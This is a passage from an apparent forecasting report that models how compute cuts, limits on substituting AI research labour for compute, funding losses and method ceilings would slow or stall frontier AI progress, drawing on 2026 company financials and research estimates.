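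The frozen company's horizon also grows much more here than in the first calculation, rising about 11-fold in a decade at β = 1 instead of 3.3-fold. This is because the flow model treats progress as one continuous training run, so a company on constant compute keeps adding to its best model indefinitely, whereas the first calculation fixes the size of every run. Real developers are somewhere in between, since they continue to train existing models but sometimes have to start from scratch to adopt a new design. Starting again is especially slow on a tenth of the compute, so the flow model probably understates the damage from a cut.

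The sixfold median differs from the fivefold example because it comes from simulations that vary all the inputs. If r is 2.5, a sixfold slowdown requires a β of about 1.7. The interval is wide mostly because the current speed of software progress is uncertain. With the other inputs fixed, changing the capability level at which the cut happens only moves the slowdown between 5.2 and about 6. The simulations assume that the company cuts experiments, automated researchers and final training runs in the same proportion. A company free to protect its most valuable work might slow down somewhat less.

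### How research responds to compute

The value of r depends on the elasticity of research effort to experiment compute. If this elasticity is a constant e, a tenfold cut in compute divides research effort by 10^e. Nobody has measured e directly, and the available values come from opinion, assumption and accounting.

The AI Futures team polled AI researchers and estimated that ten times the experiment compute would multiply research effort by about 2.5, an elasticity of 0.4. The researchers know the work, but few can have seen their own team's compute change tenfold while everything else stayed the same.

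Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes, without estimating it, an elasticity of one half, so quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress. This elasticity covers more than r, because Gan's research compute includes training stronger models. If e is set to one half, research effort falls 3.2-fold after a tenfold cut.

Another way to estimate the elasticity is from budgets. A company that wants the most research for its money shifts spending between staff and compute until an extra dollar on either buys the same improvement. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's elasticity then equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training frontier models. If the rest is compute, and compute for experiments matters in proportion to that share, its elasticity is about two thirds, and a tenfold cut in compute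 lowers research effort 4.6-fold. But Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate for OpenAI in which the shares are reversed. Compute then has an elasticity of about one third, and the same cut lowers research effort only 2.2-fold.

These budget-based figures are upper estimates if parallel research projects duplicate one another (λ below 1). They also assume that companies know what compute is worth to them. If companies misjudge this, estimates based on their spending shares may misstate compute's actual effect. Outsiders also do not know the shares well, because companies do not publish how many of their employees do research or what they spend on running AI systems for it.

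The disagreement affects the final result less than might be expected. The table applies the formula for N to a tenfold cut:

| Basis for the elasticity | Fall in research effort (r) | Slowdown, β = 0.5 | Slowdown, β = 1 | Slowdown, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour has two thirds of the weight | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| Poll of researchers | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| Square-root assumption | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
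| Salaries take a third of the cost | 4.6 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 7.7 |

Every value falls within the simulation's interval of 3.5 to 8. Doubling r raises the slowdown by only 41% at β = 1, because a company with slower research spends longer at each capability level and can partly compensate with better software.

The same estimates help narrow down β. If experiment compute is the only input to research, its elasticity is λ. With Whitfill and colleagues' value of 0.95 for λ/β, an elasticity of 0.4 gives a β of about 0.42, and 0.5 gives about 0.53. The illustrative 0.5 is therefore reasonable under their main assumption. If labour has two thirds of the weight, an elasticity of 0.4 for compute implies a λ of 1.2 and a β of nearly 1.3, so software progress fades much faster after a freeze.

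### Reasons to distrust a constant elasticity

The formula assumes that the elasticity stays the same over a tenfold range. That assumption may fail if compute and researchers depend heavily on each other. A team with ten times as many chips may run short of ideas worth testing, while a team with a tenth as many may have plenty of ideas but be unable to test them at a useful scale. A team can therefore lose more from a tenfold cut than it gains from a tenfold increase, in which case the poll's figure of 2.5 would be too low for a cut.

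The size of experiments could also matter more than their total number. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats all experiment compute alike. But larger models may require larger experiments, because a method that works on a small model can fail on a big one. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) offers an alternative equation, in which research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

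number of experiments = x · (research compute / training compute)

Research compute here means the compute for experiments, and x is how many times smaller than frontier scale an experiment can be while remaining just as informative. If an experiment at a thousandth of frontier scale meets that standard, x is 1,000. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about nine dollars for experiments for each dollar on final runs, which would have paid for nine experiments at full scale or 9,000 at a thousandth of it.

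On this view, growing compute never raised the number of useful experiments, as long as compute for training and experiments grew at the same rate. Past software progress must have come from other inputs, such as more researchers. A freeze would remove the contribution of larger training runs but would not otherwise slow software research if the number of researchers kept growing. Cutting compute for training and experiments by the same proportion would also leave the number of experiments unchanged, provided the company accepted smaller training runs. If compute fell to a tenth and the company still needed tests at the old frontier scale, it could run only a tenth as many.

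The evidence does not show which equation is closer to the truth. Researchers have used changes in relative prices to try to estimate how well labour can replace experiment compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. The best test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, but this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. Companies could spend even less by asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves a full account of compute's roles in AI research to future work.

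### Cuts while total compute keeps growing

The sixfold slowdown applies to a company whose compute falls and stays down. A company that shifts chips away from research while buying more of them would recover faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) works out an example for the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes this period lasts 18 months when half of all compute goes to capability research and total compute doubles every six months. Halving the research share lengthens the period to only 22.1 months, because by the later stages the company has far more chips.

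The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes rules that would reserve 95% of a company's compute for customers and published safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. Starting from Gan's 50%, this is a tenfold cut, and by the same formula, 18 months of progress would take about 33 months. If total compute also stopped growing at the outset, that progress would take about 100 months, compared with 32 if the research share stayed at 50%. A single tenfold cut delays progress relatively little when compute keeps growing, because compute that doubles every six months makes up the loss in 20 months. This result depends on Gan's assumption that the doubling continues.

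### When slower progress counts as a stall

Progress never stops completely in any of these models. A limit on compute slows it, and ending it would take some other cause, such as methods that cannot improve further. But the definition of a stall allows for a little progress, so a long enough freeze would eventually meet it. With the growth rates used for the freeze, average progress over 18 months drops below 10% of the reference rate about 3.6 years after compute stops growing if β = 0.5, and after about 2.2 years if β = 1. If training accumulates as a flow, the β = 1 figure doubles to about 4.4 years.

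A sudden cut could look like a stall much sooner. At the long-run growth rates, with β = 1 and r = 2.5, the horizon gains less than 0.3 doublings in the first 18 months after a tenfold cut. That gain is about 1.4 ECI points, well below the limit of 2.25, so the period would count as a stall as soon as the definition could be applied.

A slowdown is harder to tell from a stall at the recent pace of progress. Suppose progress is running at the reference rate of three doublings a year, half of it from software, when the cut comes. The rate immediately drops to 0.3 doublings a year, exactly the threshold for a stall. With β = 0.5 and r = 2.5, the best model gains less than one ECI point in the first six months, which observers could easily mistake for no progress at all. The rate then recovers to nearly 0.4 doublings a year, and the gain over the first 18 months is about 2.7 points, just enough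 to count as a slowdown. It would still count as one until about four and a half years after the cut, when software improvements become so hard to find that average progress falls below the stall threshold.

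## Whether AI researchers can make up for scarce compute

A company that cannot get more compute can still add research labour by hiring people or running AI systems that do researchers' work. Software may keep improving at close to its old pace if this labour can replace the missing experiments, but otherwise the extra researchers will mostly wait for chips. When AI labour is growing fast, the assumption about whether labour can replace experiments can change a forecast more than any other.

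### Substitution in numbers

Economists often describe how well one input replaces another with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. For AI research it takes the form

R = (θ · E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − θ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

R is research effort, which replaces experiment compute in the ideas-production equation. E is experiment compute, L is research labour, and θ is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%, where σ is the elasticity of substitution.

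When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, the scarce input sets a limit. At exactly 1, the function becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, R = E^θ · L^(1−θ). The table sets θ to 0.5 and starts with one unit of each input:

| | Easy substitution (σ = 2) | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | Poor substitution (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort with 10× the labour, same compute | 4.3× | 3.2× | 1.8× |
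| Effort with 100× the labour, same compute | 30× | 10× | 1.98× |
| Limit as labour keeps growing | None | None | 2× |
| Labour needed to offset a tenfold cut in compute | 2.8× | 10× | No amount is enough |

At σ = 0.5 the function is R = 1 / (0.5/E + 0.5/L). Ten times the labour shrinks the second term from 0.5 to 0.05 but leaves the first at 0.5, so effort rises only to 1/0.55, or about 1.8 times its original level. After a tenfold cut in compute, even unlimited labour would restore effort to only a fifth of its original level.

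### Estimates from four AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from what AI companies bought as prices changed. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Eleven came from DeepMind. Their simpler version, with a separate starting level for each company, is

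ln(E/L) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of compute)

This gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so companies can easily substitute labour for compute and vice versa. At that value, if the price of compute fell tenfold relative to wages, a company would use about 380 times as much compute per employee.

Their other version counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, assuming that larger models need larger tests. This adds training compute to the regression, and σ falls to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

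The versions give different results because they price compute differently, either per FLOP or per near-frontier experiment. A FLOP became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, as they would if compute could replace labour. But frontier models grew faster than the price of a FLOP fell, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share on compute even as these experiments became more expensive, so they probably couldn't replace compute with labour.

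Adding training compute changed σ, which counts against the simpler version because, as Whitfill and Wu note, σ should have stayed the same if that version were right. But the experiments version relies on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Once the regression holds training compute fixed, only headcount can still vary with prices, so the −0.10 estimate reflects how companies hired, not how they used experiments.

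The ratio of one third also looks wrong, since OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments as on final runs in 2024. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimates of σ, but if the ratio shifted over the decade, both estimates could be off. Whitfill and Wu warn that the experiments version could be badly wrong.

Taken literally, the experiments version also implies that, with σ at zero and a constant number of experiments, research effort has not grown since 2014. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year over that period, which could have happened without more research effort only if ideas had not become harder to find. More likely, the number of useful experiments rose or σ is above zero.

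In both versions, the headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also treat all researchers as equally skilled and assume that AI contributed no research labour before 2025. They say their results are sensitive to the choice of model and urge caution.

In their robustness checks, σ never exceeds 0.13 in the experiments version. It varies more in the simpler version, from 2.77 down to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. A σ of 0.89 makes the inputs complements, but with equal weights, ten times the labour would still raise effort 2.9-fold, compared with 3.2-fold in the Cobb-Douglas case, and adding still more labour could eventually raise it over 300-fold. A forecast of a few years therefore depends much more on whether σ is near 0 or near 2 than on whether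 it is slightly above or below 1.

### An experiment to settle it

A randomised trial of staff and compute could show how well researchers can make up for scarce compute, but only if the amounts differ a lot between teams. With equal weights on labour and compute, and compute held fixed, doubling a team's labour raises its research effort by 46% if substitution is easy, 41% in the Cobb-Douglas case and 33% if substitution is poor. Ordinary differences between projects could easily hide gaps this small, and research managers' guesses about the effect of doubling staff would have to be implausibly precise to distinguish the cases. A tenfold increase in labour would separate them clearly, multiplying effort by 4.3, 3.2 and 1.8 respectively.

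The trial would also need to vary the size of the model the findings are meant for. If teams with the same staff and compute progress more slowly when their methods have to work on larger models, the experiments version is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues list this dependence on scale as an open question. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials, but until they or the companies report results, a forecaster has to allow for both versions.

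### AI researchers also need compute

AI systems could supply far more research labour than hiring could, but they run on chips. Whitfill and Wu write total labour as

L = H + A · K / c

where H is human labour, K is the compute that runs AI researchers, and c is the compute that one such researcher needs at the starting level of software efficiency, A. Here A counts twice, because Whitfill and Wu assume that better software also lets each chip run more AI researchers.

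A company with a fixed supply of chips has to divide them between running AI researchers and running the experiments they propose. Automation therefore makes research more vulnerable to a cut in compute. In the Cobb-Douglas case with equal weights, a tenfold cut across all research compute lowers effort 3.2-fold if all the labour is human, 4.3-fold if AI supplies half of it, and tenfold if AI supplies all of it. The last figure is the same for any value of σ, because labour and experiments both shrink tenfold.

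Companies have already begun to use compute this way. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not give the starting share, which must have been 1% or less.

When compute is constant instead of shrinking, better software still adds AI researchers, who can improve the software further. Whitfill and Wu work out when this loop would run away, with software efficiency growing ever faster. In the notation used here, where λ measures how much extra effort helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find, the conditions are:

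- With σ above 1, λ/β has to exceed 1.
- With σ equal to 1, λ/β has to exceed 1/(1 − θ), which is 2 if compute and labour have equal weight.
- With σ below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

The estimate of λ/β for OpenAI, 0.95, falls just short of the condition for easy substitution. Forethought's median of 1.2 meets that condition but not the one for Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, and its range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes both outcomes. So a company could escape a compute limit through AI labour alone only if substitution is easy enough and research returns are high enough.

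The time needed for each round of improvement is another obstacle. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the time per round rapidly approaches zero. A frontier training run takes about two months, and would take ten times as long on a tenth of the chips. Growth could still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in finite time.

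### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham, Whitfill and their seven co-authors avoid the need to know the exact research function. Their *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks how much one gain in capability contributes to the next, and breaks this feedback into three measurable parts:

strength of feedback = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to software efficiency

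If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates even if human labour and compute stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their rough calibration works as follows:

1. The return to research is the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research inputs. Both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
2. Across models, each unit of growth in the natural logarithm of training compute goes with about 6.5 ECI points. They assume that software efficiency has the same effect, which makes a tenfold gain worth about 15 points.
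3. For the product to reach 1, each extra ECI point therefore has to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Nobody has measured that last response directly. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. On these figures, the feedback strength is about 0.56, which is not yet enough to sustain an acceleration by itself.

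The 9% figure is probably too high as an average, because staff tend to overestimate their gains and labour is only one input to research. But it may be too low for the latest models, since the response seems to be rising. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration very loose in a note for METR, and describe it as a first draft.

Feedback speeds up progress even when its strength is below 1. If each 1% of progress leads to another 0.56%, which leads to a further 0.31% and so on, the total approaches 2.3%. A constant feedback strength s eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − s). But feedback can only amplify what compute and human labour contribute. If the growth of those inputs halves and s stays the same, the pace of progress halves in the long run. If labour is a poor substitute for compute, scarce compute would also lower s, so progress would slow by more than half.

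### Why an acceleration could fizzle

Even feedback above 1 might produce only what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Experiments, training compute, the compute that runs AI researchers, good data and human judgement could each become a bottleneck. Whitfill and Cunningham do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

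A spurt could also end because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half the compute. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, training needs 55% as much compute as before, a 1.8-fold gain. Improving that step further can never raise the gain above 2-fold. Some steps can also be improved only so far. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, no improvement can more than double its speed.

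Some evidence suggests that AI agents run out of easy improvements quickly. METR had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow task, so they are weak evidence about research in general.

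A shortage of compute might also make new algorithms less useful, because some seem to help large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues write an extreme version of this as capability = min(A, T) · T, where A is the level of algorithmic progress and T is training compute. Better algorithms then add nothing once A exceeds T, so research on constant compute would eventually stop raising capability. However, growing compute budgets may be why researchers found methods that favour large runs. With fixed budgets, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

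### Two readings of 2026

AI already seems to be doing much more of the companies' research, judging by their own figures. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In a test of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. The Indian Express reports that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimate they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

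None of these figures measures the pace of research. Engineers can write eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this much extra code implies that AI coding agents more than doubled researchers' total output, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his METR colleagues disagree. Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found it revealed little, because of its small sample, its framing and because people have difficulty judging their own gains.

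Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. If the rest of their calibration is right, Naam's estimate implies that AI made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 ECI points, and that the feedback would eventually speed up progress by 11% to 25%.

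Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the rest of Naam's case, which is that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that returns diminish, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. Above all, Naam saw no sign in September 2026 that progress had sped up. The record of public models supports him, since their best ECI score rose steadily by about 15 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas do find an acceleration, but they also find that each unit of progress has taken more research spending than the last.

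Anthropic's unreleased models are the main evidence against Naam. After his essay came out, METR used data he did not have to estimate that the company's progress had become 1.9 times as fast. But the estimate depends heavily on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI tends to improve fastest.

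Anthropic had not announced a sustained doubling of its pace. In September, it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Opus 5.5, according to thezvi. In early November, it warned in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

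METR could be right about the speed-up and Cunningham and colleagues right that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself, because feedback with a strength of 0.56 would eventually make progress 2.3 times as fast without being self-sustaining. METR's lowest estimate, 1.1 times, also fits Naam's view.

More importantly, none of this evidence comes from a company that was short of compute in the relevant sense. Anthropic's research compute grew roughly 7-fold in the year to mid-2026, and Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* cites critics who point out that the company's spending on compute was growing faster than its models' capabilities. METR saw no significant bottleneck, but a shortage of experiments would be hard to see while compute was growing so fast. AI researchers who are very productive with plenty of chips may be much less productive when chips are scarce.

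### Using a range in the forecast

Since the data do not determine σ, a forecaster should run the forecast with several values and report all the results. The Cobb-Douglas value, σ = 1, is a reasonable middle choice because it lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, but no direct evidence supports it.

The table shows what this implies if spending stays flat and compute grows 1.49-fold a year. The calculation weights compute and labour equally, assumes a return to research of 1 and uses the earlier estimate of 0.454 for the elasticity of the time horizon to training compute. Each entry is the average doubling time over the first three years, ignoring the lag in software progress and the unexplained extra progress since 2024. Before the slowdown, the time horizon doubles about every 7 months.

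| How well labour replaces compute | Research labour grows 3× a year | Research labour grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ near 0) | 23 months | 23 months |
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 19 months | 18 months |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 16 months | 10 months |
| Easily (σ = 2) | 15 months | 8 months |

If AI does most of the research, flat spending would allow labour to grow roughly threefold a year. Better chips contribute 1.49-fold, and software efficiency would need to double each year to supply the rest. With threefold growth, the choice of σ changes the doubling time by only eight months. The choice matters much more if labour grows tenfold a year, which would require AI researchers to become far more capable or the company to give them a growing share of its chips. Moving chips would leave fewer for experiments, so the right-hand column is too optimistic for a company that does this.

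Every combination in the table counts as a slowdown under this report's definitions. Even if labour easily substitutes for compute and grows tenfold, the time horizon doubles only about 1.5 times a year, half the reference rate.

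## What could stop progress outright

In the models so far, limits on compute slow progress, and progress stalls only after a deep cut in compute or several years without compute growth. These results depend on the assumptions that investors keep paying for chips, that current methods keep improving with more compute, and that developers have enough data. If one of these assumptions failed, progress might stop sooner.

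### Loss of funding

The two leading independent AI companies were in very different financial positions in late 2026:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter | About $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | About 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Cash | Expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 | $131 billion on hand |

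The quarterly results, including OpenAI's adjusted loss, come from *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026). *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Financial Times put the loss at $13.5 billion. The Financial Times probably counted costs that the adjusted figure leaves out.

OpenAI depends on new money. It expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027 even if revenue triples to $105 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Its revenue figures have also been unreliable. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, recounts that in October the company reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

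Anthropic nearly covers its running costs. Its net loss was $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge caused mainly by a rise in the company's own valuation. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had spent only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

The bigger risk for Anthropic is what it has promised to spend. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that in September the company had $518 billion of compute commitments that it largely could not cancel. A later New York Times tally reached $807 billion, though some of those agreements depend on how much capacity suppliers deliver. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) notes that Anthropic has to book much of this capacity years before it knows how much customers will use.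 Its revenue grew 2.5-fold between the first and second quarters but only 1.5-fold between the second and third.

#### The case for a collapse

In *AI Is Slowing Down*, Zitron (2026) argues that the industry needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to survive. Developers have planned 190 gigawatts of data centres, which he prices at $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion. He also cites Nvidia's estimate of $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt, which would bring the total to $15 trillion to $19 trillion. He estimates that banks issue barely $250 billion of data centre debt a year and would need to issue two to four times as much. The economist Paul Kedrosky, whom he cites, sees share sales by the largest technology companies as a sign that debt is getting harder to raise.

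In *美国正将经济押注于“扩展”人工智能* (roughly, "America is betting its economy on scaling AI"), the economist Servaas Storm (2025) predicts that $5 trillion of planned data centre investment will not pay off, partly because the cost of running models is rising faster than revenue.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later. OpenAI's adjusted operating margin also improved, from −150% to −109% in a single quarter. Zitron calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $174 billion a year by 2029 to pay for its compute. Its revenue would reach that level if it grew about 40% a year from its third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year. But he based his calculation on commitments of about $375 billion, which have since more than doubled.

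His total for the industry also assumes that developers build everything they have planned. If they built half of it, they would need much less money, and compute would grow more slowly rather than collapse.

#### How investment could stop suddenly

Investment can fall sharply even while demand is growing, because companies buy chips to meet the growth in demand. Economists call this the accelerator effect. Suppose a company has doubled its capacity each year, from 100 units to 200 to 400, so its last order was for 200. If it expects demand to double again, it orders 400. If it expects demand to grow by 25%, it orders only 100, half its last order. If it expects no growth, it orders only replacements.

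Investors can amplify the fall because they also act on expectations. In October 2026, doubts about how soon AI spending would pay off contributed to a worldwide selloff in technology shares. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

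Some of the money also comes from companies that sell AI developers their chips and data centres. Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* (2026) reports that a group including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft agreed to buy $26 billion worth of Anthropic's shares when the company offered them to the public in November. If AI companies cut their orders, these suppliers would lose revenue just when their customers needed more money from them.

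Investors were still funding OpenAI in November, when it raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. This was the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026). The valuation was lower than OpenAI had first sought, and even the full $20 billion would cover only half of the cash it expects to burn in 2027.

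#### What a bust would do to research

A bust would first reduce orders for new chips. Installed chips would keep running, because their owners could not recover the purchase price and would still earn money whenever customers paid more than the cost of power and upkeep. If a company went bankrupt, its creditors would have the same reason to keep the chips in use. Some new capacity would still arrive under existing contracts.

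A company short of cash might move chips from research to paying customers. In 2025, OpenAI's compute was split roughly evenly between the two. If it moved half of its research chips, research would have a quarter of the compute and customers would have three quarters. If customers bought the extra capacity at current prices, quarterly revenue would rise by $5 billion, from $10 billion to $15 billion, which is less than half of the increase OpenAI needs to break even. Even if it used every chip to serve customers, it would lose about $0.9 billion a quarter. Prices would probably also fall in a bust.

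The table shows how far the time horizon would grow after such a move under the flow model of training. The calculations assume that training and experiments lose the same share of compute, that β = 1, and that the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute is 0.4.

| Research compute | Doublings in the first 12 months | Doublings in the first 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 4-fold a year | 1.7 | 2.6 |
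| Stops growing | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Halves, then stops growing | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Halving research compute would therefore cause a slowdown. Progress in the first year would be about two fifths of what continued compute growth would have brought, and about a quarter of the reference rate of three doublings a year. If compute never recovered, the slowdown would become a stall after about four years, only a few months earlier than if compute had stopped growing without being halved. A much deeper cut, such as the tenfold one, could cause a stall straight away.

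A funding bust is reversible. The company would keep its models and its knowledge of how to train them, and investors could return. But rebuilding the supply of new compute could take several years, because of the lead times for data centres and chip factories.

### A ceiling in the method

Progress could also stop, even with plenty of money, if current methods reached their limit. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that language models can lead to truly advanced AI. He believes it will take "world models", which learn from physical data as well as text (Landymore, *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks generalise poorly outside their training data and that making them larger won't fix this.

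The uneven abilities of current models suggest that they don't understand the world as people do. *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that models now outperform people on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics, but that a top model could read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time. A model that understood the world as people do should find reading a clock much easier.

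The results of 2026 show no sign that models are close to a ceiling. The best model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. A single benchmark is weak evidence, but the ECI and METR's time horizon also kept rising. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) quotes the index's conclusion that capability is "accelerating, not plateauing".

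These results rule out a ceiling below today's level, but there could still be one above it. LeCun's argument is also mostly about where current methods can lead, rather than how fast they improve. Language models could fall short of human-level intelligence and still get better for another decade.

If there is a ceiling, progress would slow as models approached it. Even if the ceiling were only two doublings of the time horizon away, an S-curve that started at the reference rate would take about two and a half years to meet the definition of a stall. Progress could resume only once researchers found a way past the ceiling, and nobody can say how long that would take.

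### The rising cost of reasoning

Since 2024, companies have improved their models partly through reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning training, and by letting finished models reason longer before they answer. In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, made a more quantitative argument that both approaches take exponentially more compute for each further gain, and that reinforcement learning is especially inefficient.

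His main evidence was two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a mathematics competition, letting the model use 100 times as much compute per answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times as much compute. Data from OpenAI's next model, o3, fitted the same pattern.

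Ord then compared these gains with the 100-fold increases in pretraining compute that separated GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. He made an educated guess at how much extra compute would give a similar improvement:

| Where the extra compute goes | Increase that matches one GPT generation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100× |
| Reasoning for longer in use | 1,000× |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000,000× |

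Scaling up reinforcement learning looked cheap at first because it started from almost no compute. In Ord's example, increasing its compute tenfold between o1 and o3 raised the total cost of training by only about a tenth. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total 5.5-fold. xAI said it had roughly matched the two with Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord thought there might be one more jump in reasoning after GPT-5, but that the cheap gains would then end. Longer reasoning could still help, but companies have to pay for it every time someone uses the model.

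If Ord is right, progress slows but does not stop. If spending stayed flat and compute per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would take about six years, and a million-fold increase about 35. But companies can also spend on pretraining. A developer with ten times the budget that increased pretraining and reinforcement learning equally would gain about two thirds of a GPT generation, assuming the two effects add. Ord believed that pretraining had stopped scaling, so this gain depends on whether larger pretraining runs still improve models.

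Ord's figures also describe the effect of more compute when methods stay the same. If a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about 15 ECI points, as estimated earlier, a GPT generation is worth about 30, and the 16 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra are about half a generation. At Ord's rates, that gain would have taken over 1,000 times as much reinforcement learning or about 40 times as much reasoning per answer. It more likely came from larger training runs combined with better methods. If training compute had kept growing 5-fold a year and software efficiency 3.5-fold, the two would have been more than enough to produce it. The comparison is rough because it converts results on a few benchmarks into a general index.

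### Steps too large to fund

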